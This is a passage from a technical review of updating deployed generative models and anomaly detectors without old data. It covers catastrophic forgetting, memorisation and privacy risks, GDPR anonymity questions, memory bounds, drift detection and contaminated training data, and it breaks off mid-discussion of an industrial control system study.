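# Updating a deployed generative model without its old data: rehearsal-free continual adaptation and the problem of forgetting

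## What goes wrong when a deployed model learns only from new data

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, which lets it produce new examples, reconstruct existing ones or assign them a probability. Language models are generative models, as are the autoencoders that factories and physics laboratories use to detect faults. Engineers usually train such a model once, on a fixed collection of data, then deploy it. Eventually the incoming data stop resembling the training data. This change, called distribution shift, can happen because a lamp ages, a supplier changes or users start asking about other things.

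The simplest way to update a deployed model is naive fine-tuning, which continues training on the new data alone. The model learns the new data, but its performance on all earlier data tends to degrade severely, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on old and new data together avoids most of this loss, but the old data may no longer exist, or may be held by someone who cannot share them. Rehearsal-free methods are meant for these cases. They keep no examples from earlier data for later training, though they may use examples that the old model generates.

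Forgetting is easiest to see in an anomaly detector, a system that learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that fit poorly. After a careless update, it flags inputs that were normal last year.

### From normal data to an alarm

Faults are rare and nobody can list them all in advance, so most detectors learn from normal examples only. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, describes the main types of model that can learn this way.

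The simplest is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses an input x into a short code z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt version. The code is too short to hold everything, so the networks rely on regularities in the training data and reconstruct inputs that lack them poorly. The reconstruction error can therefore also serve as an anomaly score, a measure of how badly an input fits. However, Duarte and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with a long code and very flexible networks ends up copying any input, including anomalies.

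A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns this into a probability model. Its encoder outputs a distribution over codes, q(z|x), and its decoder outputs a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). The exact probability of x requires an integral over all codes that nobody can compute, so training maximises a lower bound on log p(x) instead:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a simple fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. It is a KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The model generates an example by drawing a code from p(z) and decoding it. Both terms can contribute to the anomaly score. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026), which looks for unusual records in data on people's choices, adds the KL term to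 a reconstruction term that accounts for how much variation the model predicts in each variable.

Normalizing flows avoid the bound. A flow is a chain of invertible transformations f that maps the data onto a standard Gaussian. Because every step is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact probability of any input: log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|. The natural score is the negative log-likelihood, which is high for improbable inputs but can be slow to compute. *It's not a FAD* (2025) tests flows for the Large Hadron Collider at a data rate of 40 MHz, and proposes a faster substitute because the exact score requires solving a differential equation for every input.

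Diffusion models learn from noisy copies of the training data. At each noise level, a network estimates the direction in which the data become more probable, and repeated small steps in that direction turn pure noise into a realistic example. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, to detect anomalies, the model reconstructs a "normal" version of a suspicious input, and the difference between the two is the anomaly score.

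Likelihood is less reliable than it looks, although it seems the more principled score. In high dimensions, a few directions with very little variation can dominate it. Duarte and colleagues note that flows sometimes assign a higher likelihood to foreign data than to their own training data. Even a perfect density estimate would not guarantee good detection.

The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs flagged, but raises the false negative rate, which is the share of anomalies missed. Engineers usually have no anomalies to tune on, so they tend to choose a threshold that fixes the false positive rate. Radar systems do this explicitly. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes thresholds that meet a prescribed probability of false alarm. In *Rethinking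 Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) set the threshold at the 97.5th percentile of the scores on the training data, so roughly one normal input in forty triggers a false alarm. That rate holds only while normal data keep the distribution they had in training.

### Three ways for normal data to change

Weatherly and Lin illustrate gradual drift with a factory that inspects magnetic tiles for cracks. The camera sensor degrades, the light changes with the seasons, and batches of material vary a little. The images look the same from one day to the next, but after a year they look different. Weatherly and Lin simulate this drift by applying increasingly strong alterations to the same tile images over ten steps. One series shifts the colours, another blurs the images, and a third, geometric series rotates and warps them. Gradual drift can still do harm, as all six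 detectors they tested finished the geometric series at chance level, including two that replayed stored images from earlier steps.

When a network switches to a new protocol, the statistics of normal traffic can change abruptly for the intrusion detector watching it. *CLeAN* (2026) gives this as an example of a rapid shift, alongside attacks on the system. An update should absorb the protocol change but not the attack, yet an operator may be unable to tell from the statistics alone which has occurred.

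The situation is different when a new category arrives, such as when an inspection line that has only handled bottles starts to handle cables as well. The old normal data still apply because bottles keep coming, so the detector has to be right about both. Most benchmarks take this form. Bugarin, Bugaric and colleagues (2024), for instance, treat each new product as a new task, meaning one data distribution in the sequence a model must learn.

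Real records seldom divide cleanly into distinct periods. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo, 2026) points out that in tables of network traffic, two weeks may be nearly identical, while a single week may contain a large shift partway through.

In all these cases, leaving the model unchanged also causes problems. According to *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025), autoencoders and VAEs used on accelerators can give higher reconstruction errors after the data drift, which makes healthy equipment look faulty. Drift can also make a detector miss real defects if it lowers their errors below the threshold. *DINAMO* (Gavrikov and García Pardiñas, 2025) describes the shift workers who check data quality at particle physics experiments as also struggling with frequent changes in operating conditions.

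### Two Gaussians

An example with one input variable shows what an update can do. Suppose the old normal data follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian, and the detector flags any point more than three standard deviations from the model's mean. Then a new kind of normal data arrives, following N(4,1).

The old detector accepts values from −3 to 3, so it wrongly flags about 84% of the new data. Naive fine-tuning moves the model to N(4,1), and the accepted range becomes 1 to 7. The new data now pass, but the detector wrongly flags about 84% of the old data.

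If the old data are still available, the engineer can fit one Gaussian to equal amounts of old and new data. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 5, with 1 from the spread within each group and 4 from the distance between each group's mean and the common mean. Three standard deviations are now about 6.7, so the detector accepts everything from −4.7 to 8.7. False alarms nearly disappear, but the detector also accepts readings of −4 and 8, each of which is four of the nearest normal group's standard deviations from that group's mean.

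The fitted Gaussian is just as wrong in the middle of the range. It rates 2 as the most normal value, although real data are only about a quarter as dense there as at 0 or 4. Under a three-sigma rule, 2 is a borderline case because it lies only two standard deviations from the center of each group. The error is clearer if the new data are centered at 10 instead of 4. The fitted mean is then 5, so the detector gives 5 a perfect score, even though it lies five standard deviations from the center of each group.

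A mixture of two Gaussians, with means 0 and 4, avoids both errors. It flags only values more than three standard deviations from both means.

| Detector | Accepts | Old normal data flagged | New normal data flagged | Anomaly at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, N(0,1) | −3 to 3 | 0.3% | 84% | flagged |
| After naive fine-tuning, N(4,1) | 1 to 7 | 84% | 0.3% | flagged |
| One Gaussian for both, N(2,5) | −4.7 to 8.7 | almost none | almost none | accepted |
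| Two-component mixture | −3 to 7 | 0.1% | 0.1% | flagged |

The same choice between separate and shared Gaussians arises in practical anomaly detectors. One popular method, PaDiM, describes each position in an image by a Gaussian over features from a fixed, pretrained network. Keeping a separate set of Gaussians for every product makes memory grow with the number of products, so Bugarin and colleagues average the old and new parameters into a single Gaussian per position. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) compares the two options for another detector with a fixed network. Re-estimating one shared Gaussian as categories arrived changed detection on earlier categories, even though the network's weights stayed the same. With separate Gaussians, choosing the nearest one worked about as well as knowing the true category.

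In the toy case, the mixture is easy to form because two numbers, a mean and a variance, summarise the old data completely, but no such summary exists for photographs of bottles.

### Why training on new data erases the old

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss, the average error on the training data, changes with each weight, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When tasks arrive in sequence, the loss for the current task is an average over only that task's data, as Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, so it doesn't include errors on the old data.

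If the Gaussian's variance is fixed at 1 and only its mean μ varies, the loss on the new data has gradient μ − 4, so training moves μ to 4. The old data would add a gradient of μ, which pulls μ towards 0. With both terms, the gradient is 2μ − 4 and training settles at 2. *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) attributes forgetting to this missing old gradient, which can't be computed without the old data.

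For a small step, the harm to an old task depends on how closely its gradient aligns with the new one. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the first-order formula. If the weights change by −ηu, where η is the step size and u the direction, the old task's loss changes by about −η g·u, where g is its gradient. At μ = 1 the old gradient is 1 and the new one is −3, so setting u to the new gradient raises the old loss by about 3η. The two gradients have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 4, so any small step there that lowers the new loss raises the old one.

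Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, adds up the whole journey. For a model that puts trainable linear weights on top of fixed features, the rise in the old task's squared-error loss is exactly

½ ΔᵀΣΔ

Here Δ is the total change in the weights, φ is the feature vector, and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the old data, so Σ describes which feature directions appear in that data. For the Gaussian, Δ is 4 and Σ is 1, so the old loss rises by 8. The old loss does not rise if an update moves the weights only in directions orthogonal to every old feature vector. But if features from both tasks share a direction and the tasks require different weights along it, no update can fit the new task fully without raising the old loss.

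This helps explain why interference is often worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, a finding in the literature that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reviews. Very different tasks may use separate directions, and near-identical tasks need the same weights. Tasks in between share directions but need conflicting changes along them.

The single Gaussian forgets partly because the model is too small, since no single Gaussian fits both groups. Neural networks, however, usually have enough capacity to fit both old and new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates this with a network that forgets its first task when it learns two in sequence, but masters both when the training data alternate between them. Extra capacity alone doesn't prevent forgetting. When the two-component mixture is trained only on new data, the best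 fit is still N(4,1), so the old component either loses all its weight or moves to 4.

Faber and colleagues built a sequence of 13 tasks from three collections of network traffic and trained a VAE on them one after another, with no protection against forgetting. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, for which 50% is chance. After the last task, the VAE averaged 42.9% across all the tasks, which is below chance. Training a separate VAE for each task and always using the right one gave 95.6%. The gap overstates what an average deployment should expect, because the selection procedure had removed tasks that resembled one another too closely. When they treated each of the three collections as one task, the single VAE reached 72.2% and the separate VAEs reached 83.7%.

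Older results for image classifiers are similar. Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, trained a network to recognize 100 kinds of object in ten batches of ten. Naive training ended at 8.6% accuracy over all 100, below the 10% a network would score by classifying the last batch perfectly and getting everything else wrong. Training on all 100 together reached 56.2%.

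Guo and colleagues argue that forgetting can harm generative models more than classifiers. In a classifier, forgetting mostly shifts the boundary between classes. A generative model has to preserve the whole distribution of the data, and an anomaly detector depends on the edges of that distribution.

However, a fall in performance does not always mean the knowledge is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new people continued, even though nothing from set A reappeared in the training data. After that, recall of set A slowly declined for good.

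Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to early updates that push all the internal representations in one common direction, which hides the old facts without disturbing their arrangement relative to each other. Removing this common shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which do accumulate. The study looked at facts in Transformers, so the same split may not apply to anomaly scores. Still, a detector that suddenly does badly on old data may have lost less than its error rate suggests.

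### An old problem

In 1982, Stephen Grossberg described the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a system that retains what it has learned (stability) tends to be worse at learning anything new (plasticity), and vice versa. Four years later, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that neural networks would forget little, because the many small weight changes for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

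In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. After one round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. Even its answer to 2 + 1, which was in both sets, got worse. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights did not help enough. McCloskey and Cohen called the interference catastrophic because it was much worse than anything they knew of in people.

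Roger Ratcliff found the same in models of recognition memory in 1990. He also found that as the networks learned more, they got worse at telling items they had studied from items they had never seen, which bears closely on anomaly detection.

The problem persists in deep learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) calls forgetting a long-standing obstacle and considers whether poor internal representations are partly to blame. If they are, better training might reduce it. Most work assumes forgetting will happen and tries to limit it.

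Three families of method work without stored data. Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that limits how far an update changes the old model's weights or outputs. In the Gaussian example, this would stop the mean short of 4. Generative replay trains on the new data mixed with examples generated by the old model, which here are draws from N(0,1). The modular approach freezes the old parts of the model and adds new ones for new tasks, as when the mixture keeps its component at 0 and gains another at 4.

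## Settling what may be kept from the old data

How badly an update goes depends partly on what is kept from the old data. For the bottle-inspection line, the options range from keeping the photographs themselves to keeping only the deployed detector.

| Kept from the old data | For the bottle line | Does "rehearsal-free" allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | last year's photographs | no |
| Compressed examples | thumbnails of the photographs | no |
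| Stored features | a network's internal activations for each photograph | disputed |
| Summary statistics | averages and variances of those activations | usually |
| A generator | a model that produces new bottle pictures | disputed |
| The old weights alone | the deployed detector | yes |

The order is rough, since a large generator may preserve more than a handful of averages.

Smith and colleagues set the strictest limits. They want to do without stored examples, generated examples and "inverted" examples, which are images an optimiser reconstructs from a trained network. They still count elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as rehearsal-free, although it needs an importance value for every weight, computed from the old data. EWC uses these values to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. They also describe prototypes, typically one average feature vector per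 class, as a way to avoid forgetting without storing data.

Storing individual feature vectors is more contentious. In *Continual Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection*, Dalle Pezze, Anello and colleagues (2024) classify stored activations as a compressed form of replay, which mixes old examples into new training. So storing one vector per class can count as keeping "no data" while storing one per photograph does not, although the two are identical for a class with a single photograph.

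Researchers disagree about keeping generators mainly because they disagree about privacy. In *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train detectors for faked faces and keep only small add-on modules for an image generator, which they say avoids the privacy and security risks of storing faces. Smith and colleagues reject generators partly because a generator may memorise sensitive training data. A method is strictly rehearsal-free if it uses neither stored nor generated examples of the old data.

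### Why the data have to go

Privacy rules out keeping anything that can be traced to a person. That includes thumbnails, because a thumbnail of a face still shows the face, and it includes features, generators and weights if an attacker can recover someone's data from them. But the deadline for deleting private data is often known in advance. Smith and colleagues mention companies that may use customer data for a few hours or a day before deleting it, which leaves time to compute averages or train a generator.

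Licences restrict copying and use whether or not anyone is identifiable, so blurring faces doesn't lift those restrictions. An average of features is hard to call a copy of a photograph, but it is less clear whether a model's weights contain one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that language models memorise only some of their training sequences, with earlier estimates between 0.1% and 10%. A model may therefore contain copies of some works but not others.

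If storage is limited, the generator may be too large to keep. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 197 kilobytes uncompressed. A generator with ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes as much space as about 200 such photographs. If storage is the only problem, a small set of real examples may take the least space, and compression lets more of them fit.

Dalle Pezze and colleagues tested this on ten industrial products that arrived one after another. Their best detector hides parts of an image and checks how well a network fills them in. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that are flagged. Naive fine-tuning scored 0.11, separate models for each product scored 0.38, and replaying 40 stored photographs scored 0.34. They then shrank the old photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, so that 64 fitted in the space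 of one, and used a second network to restore the detail. With the same image storage, this scored 0.35.

That lead is too small to mean much, and the byte count leaves out the network that restores the images. Still, heavy compression did not measurably hurt performance here. The type of compression mattered more, as storing the short codes of an autoencoder or a VAE lowered F1 to about 0.25. A VAE that stored nothing and generated the old images from noise scored 0.11 as a detector, the same as with naive fine-tuning.

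*AHC* (2026), which studies object detectors on microcontrollers, expresses the trade-off as an upper bound on forgetting. One term is ℓε√T, where ε is the compression error, T the number of tasks and ℓ a limit on how sharply the loss can change. Another term shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of stored examples. Stronger compression raises ε but makes room for more examples, so it lowers the bound only while the second term falls faster than the first rises.

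Losing access to the old data leaves the least to work with. If a supplier held the training photographs and has since closed, nobody can compute features or averages from them. Only what someone prepared beforehand remains, and often that is just the deployed model. In that case EWC is impossible because its importance values need old data, but Smith and colleagues note that a plain penalty on weight changes still works. A deployed VAE can also serve as a generator, though a plain autoencoder can't because it has no distribution from which to draw new codes.

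### Is the model safer to keep than the data?

Deleting the data but keeping the model protects people only if the model has learned general patterns rather than individual records. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted individual training images from diffusion models, showing that a model can retain individual records. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as part of the evidence that diffusion models expose more training data than generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a second network.

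Some of the highest figures for memorization come from medical images. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained diffusion models on four collections of CT, MRI and X-ray images. They generated as many images as each training set contained and searched for near-copies, including rotated and flipped ones. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. The 2025 journal version gives the same averages.

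These figures depend on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues compared each training image with its closest match in a separate set of real images, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those similarities. By that standard, about 5% of training images would count as memorised even if the "generated" images were real scans from the separate set. The comparison is fairest for the brain MRI and X-ray collections, where the two sets were the same size. For those collections, the models memorised 25% to 33% of the training images, well above the 5% baseline.

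Autoencoders can also memorise their training data, which matters for anomaly detection. Dar and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are more prone to memorisation overall. But in all three collections of 3D scans, an autoencoder paired with a Transformer memorised a larger share of the training data (40% to 58%) than either diffusion model did. On the 10,000 X-rays, the autoencoder made poor images and essentially no copies. A GAN made reasonable X-rays with essentially no copies, so a model can produce useful images without memorising its training data.

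Dar and colleagues found that models memorised less when they were smaller, had more training data or were trained on randomly altered images, and memorised more when they were trained for too long. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) describes how diffusion models first learn to produce new examples with the right statistics, and only later start to reproduce individual training examples. With a larger dataset, it takes more passes through the data before this happens. A long update on a few hundred images of a new product therefore carries a higher risk of memorisation than the original training on a large collection.

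How often a generator copies its training data also depends on the type of data. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of generated brain scans, visual inspection classed 90% of the CT scans as replicas but only 10% of the MR images of blood vessels. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) write in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* that models which risk memorising sensitive images often also learn rare diseases and uncommon devices badly. A generator can therefore leak some patients' scans and still represent the old data poorly.

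An average also hides which patients bear the risk. Earlier studies had evaluated only the average across all patients, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Moritz Knolle told the magazine that privacy that only works on average "has little meaning." Knolle and colleagues attacked medical AI models built on seven datasets to estimate the risk to each patient.

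An attacker can also learn about the training data from a model that isn't a generator. Scardace and colleagues describe membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive information from a model's outputs or internal activations. An anomaly detector's score may expose it to membership inference. An overfitted autoencoder reconstructs its training images better than new images of the same kind, so an unusually low score suggests that the image was in the training set.

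Testing for memorisation is harder than it looks, because a model can also produce a training example by predicting it well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, handle this in language models by comparing training text with similar text from after the training cutoff. They give every passage a score based on how likely the model is to produce it, then compute

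p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

where s is the passage under test and N is the number of unseen passages. A small p means that predictability alone rarely produces such a high score. On Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was therefore a false positive.

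The test can't show that a model has memorised nothing because, as Cooper and colleagues stress, failure to extract a passage is not evidence that the model didn't memorise it. Llama 3.1 70B showed signs of having memorised some book passages even though their probability was too low for anyone to expect ever to sample them. An operator who deletes the data and keeps the model has usually reduced the risk, but cannot prove that it is zero.

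### Whether a trained model is anonymous in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. The Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for keeping the GDPR's application consistent across Europe. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such models are not always anonymous and leaves national regulators to decide case by case.

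A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Deleting the training set does not by itself satisfy either condition. In assessing these likelihoods, regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the operator or anyone else. The operator can support its claim of anonymity with documents on how it limited personal data in training, made people harder to identify and tested the model against attacks.

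The EDPB also considers models trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model and the same organisation keeps using it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects later use. If the organisation has anonymised the model and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to its operation, but it would apply to any personal data collected during deployment. An update that trains on such data again raises the question of whether the model is anonymous.

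The EDPB's newer *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still in draft and were open for comment from 8 July to 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that under this draft the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply that to models, a set of weights might be anonymous for a manufacturer but not for the hospital that still has the scans.

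Another draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests replacing some or all real data with synthetic data where feasible, to reduce the personal data an organisation holds. That favours keeping generated examples over real ones, but if 68.7% of the generated examples are copies of patients' scans, the replacement does little to reduce the personal data held.

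### How much has to be kept

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study how little a learner could keep and still never forget. They judge each task by a pass-or-fail criterion, such as an average error below some limit, so each task defines a set of acceptable weights. An optimal learner must always end up with weights that are acceptable for every task so far, whatever sequence of tasks arrives. It must also treat two tasks alike if their sets of acceptable weights are identical.

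They prove that finding such weights is generally NP-hard, even for linear models with a simple limit on the error. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the learner needs "perfect memory". It must be able to reconstruct which solutions are still acceptable, keeping at least one from each group that performs identically on all possible tasks, but it need not remember all the data.

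The Gaussian with a movable mean shows the difference. Suppose any mean from −2.5 to 2.5 works for the old data, and any mean from 1.5 to 6.5 works for the new data. Means from 1.5 to 2.5 work for both, so perfect memory requires storing only those two endpoints. If a third task required a mean of at least 2.2, a learner that had stored only its current mean, say 1.6, would have no way to determine that 2.3 still works for the old data but 2.7 does not. In a neural network, the acceptable region has millions of dimensions and usually no short description.

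Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that replay should tend to beat regularisation, because stored or reconstructed examples approximate the acceptable region, whereas a penalty on weight changes assumes a shape for it that may be wrong. Their argument concerns which approximation is likely to be better, and the theorems do not rank practical methods.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, count the memory in bits. Their learner sees k classification tasks once each and may draw as many examples as it likes while a task lasts. A single rule fits all the tasks, and the learner must end with an error of at most ε on every one. Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the possible rules are, and b the number of bits per example. Chen and colleagues construct a family of rules for which every learner needs memory of order

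k · d · b / ε

Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so in the worst case no summary takes much less memory than storing a separate training set for each task. In a simple version of the proof, the early tasks contain many details and only the last task reveals which one matters, so the learner has to remember them all.

Real tasks are seldom as hard as this worst case. Images of bottles and cables share edges, lighting and camera noise, and training a detector only on normal images is a different problem from training a classifier with labels. The bound also counts all memory, including the weights. A network with ten million 32-bit weights already uses 320 million bits, so a linear bound alone doesn't show that it needs stored examples as well.

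Stronger assumptions about the data allow more encouraging results, but the assumptions may be too strong. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) argues that forgetting is inevitable for learners that carry only their current state from task to task. Yet *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that forgetting on the training data can vanish as the number of input dimensions grows, given a suitable combination of network width, sample size and number of tasks. The proof assumes that each task consists of clusters of points whose centres lie at right angles to those of other tasks. Such tasks interfere very little, so the proof covers an easy case.

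More storage doesn't always help either. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) derives an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that shrinks as the stored set grows, but a loose bound for an empty store doesn't prove that the gap is large. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) finds that a larger store can do harm when tasks are very dissimilar. In its analysis, the size of the store also matters less as the model gets bigger, so an engineer with limited memory may do better to use it for a larger model.

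The need for memory also falls sharply when old conditions return. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes over the sequence of tasks, using memory of order (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b, ignoring smaller factors. For ten tasks and an error of 1%, the leading factor drops from 1,000 with two passes to 10 with six. Seasonal changes in lighting give a factory another pass every year, but a product it has stopped making may never return.

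## Deciding whether the weights need to change

The surest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the weights alone. Data can shift without making a model useless, and an engineer can often restore a detector by changing only how it turns errors into scores. That is cheaper than retraining and easy to undo, so it makes sense to work in this order:

1. Test whether the incoming data, or the detector's scores on them, have changed by more than chance would explain.
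2. Find out whether the change is a new kind of normal or a fault. If it is a fault, repair the equipment and leave the detector as it is.
3. If the new data are normal, recalibrate, which means re-estimating the score statistics or the threshold while leaving the weights unchanged.
4. Retrain only if the recalibrated detector still misses too many faults or raises too many false alarms.

The second step is the hardest, because it usually requires information that isn't in the data. An engineer who mistakes a fault for new normal behavior will recalibrate or retrain the detector to classify the fault as normal.

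### Testing for a shift

A drift test compares recent data with older data, and its performance depends on how many readings count as recent. A few readings give a noisy average, while many readings delay detection. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that adjusts this number automatically. It keeps a window of recent readings that grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change. The paper also proves limits on how often ADWIN reports false changes or misses real ones.

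Suppose ADWIN follows a detector's alarms, with a 1 for every input the detector flags and a 0 for every other input. At each new reading it does the following:

1. It adds the reading to the window.
2. It cuts the window into an older and a newer part, trying many different places for the cut.
3. For each cut, it computes the average of each part and a margin of error for each average.
4. If the two averages differ by more than the two margins added together, it reports a change and drops old readings until no cut shows such a difference.

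The margins depend on how many readings each part holds. In the version that *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) analyses, the margin for a part with n readings is

√(ln(T³) / 2n)

where T is the length of the whole stream and every reading lies between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 1 − 2/T, all these margins hold at once, so ADWIN never drops data while the true average is constant. After an abrupt change, the error in the window's average shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of readings since the change. That is about as fast as if someone had told the program when the change occurred.

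In a stream of 10,000 readings, the margin for a group of n readings is √(13.8/n). In the two-Gaussian example, the old detector flags 0.3% of the old data and 84% of the new. If the window holds 1,000 old readings, their margin is 0.12, and ADWIN needs about 27 new readings to report the change.

A smaller shift is much harder to detect. If the share of flagged inputs rises from 2.5% to 10%, the workers get four times as many alarms. But even with 5,000 readings on each side of the cut, the two margins add up to 0.105, which is more than the difference of 0.075, so ADWIN would report nothing in the entire stream. Narrower margins would detect this shift but would also produce some false reports.

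ADWIN also follows only an average, so it can miss changes that leave the average the same. Some data from CMS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, come close to this. Julson, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied its hadron calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles such as protons, in *Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring*. The average number of hits per cell fell by about 60% between their last run of 2018 and their first run of 2022, then rose by about 188% by their last run of 2022. The final average was only about 15% above the 2018 level, although a large section of the calorimeter that had no power in 2018 was working again.

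The same average also falls during every run because the beams lose intensity as particles collide, so a sensitive test might report a change in run after run when nothing is wrong. Tracking the detector's scores, or the pattern of hits across the cells, would be more informative than tracking the overall average. Even a perfect drift test can show only that something has changed.

### A new normal or a fault?

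A dying lamp and a new lamp both change the brightness of a photograph. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains that even methods designed to cope with shifted data can mistake shifted normal examples for anomalies. It proposes training the detector from the start so that its representation of normal data stays the same under shifts. This helps with changes like brightness, but a detector that ignores brightness will also miss a dying lamp.

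The pattern of a change sometimes helps distinguish a new normal from a fault. A drop in beam intensity affects the whole calorimeter, whereas a broken channel affects one cell. Persistence can't separate the two, because a new normal lasts too, but it can help remove noise. *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection System for Online Data Quality Monitoring* (CMS ECAL Collaboration, 2023) describes a system that does this for the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures electrons and photons. The system multiplies the error maps from several consecutive periods of about 23 seconds. Random spikes fade because they rarely recur in the same place, and lasting faults stand out.

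More often the answer comes from a source outside the data, such as a maintenance log, a supplier's notice, a second sensor or an expert. At CMS, people certify which data are good enough for physics, but this doesn't guarantee that every part of the apparatus worked. The 2018 data in Julson and colleagues' study were certified even though about 40 degrees of the calorimeter's circumference had no power. A detector trained on those data learns to treat the unpowered section as normal, so the repair then looks like a shift.

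### When the detector learns the fault

If an update contains unlabelled faults, an anomaly detector can learn to accept them. In the Gaussian example, suppose 10% of the readings in an update come from a sensor stuck at 6. The fitted Gaussian then has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.14, so the three-sigma rule accepts everything from −5.5 to 6.7, including the fault. With 5% stuck readings, the upper limit would be 5.2 and the detector would still flag the fault. The damage can appear suddenly, because the detector in this example starts accepting the fault once stuck readings pass 7.5% of the update.

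The CMS ECAL Collaboration trained autoencoders on certified 2018 data from the electromagnetic calorimeter, then put them into service on the barrel in 2022 and on the two endcaps in 2023. Some towers, which are groups of 25 crystals, were already dead in 2018 and still recorded nothing in 2023. The autoencoder did not flag them because it had learned from the 2018 data that they were empty. This did no harm because the operators had a map of known bad channels, but without that map the clean display would have been misleading.

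Expert certification reduces contamination but doesn't remove it, and the certified data probably contained unknown faults as well. When the team added artificial faults to test the system, some supposedly good towers also scored above the threshold. The collaboration thinks these were very likely real faults that nobody had noticed.

How much contaminated training data reduces an anomaly detector's performance depends heavily on the type of detector. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on readings from a water-treatment testbed, each with 44 sensor and actuator values. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways, at levels from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. Two methods added readings taken during attacks on the plant, chosen either at random or for their closeness to the average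 normal reading. The third added a little random noise to normal readings.

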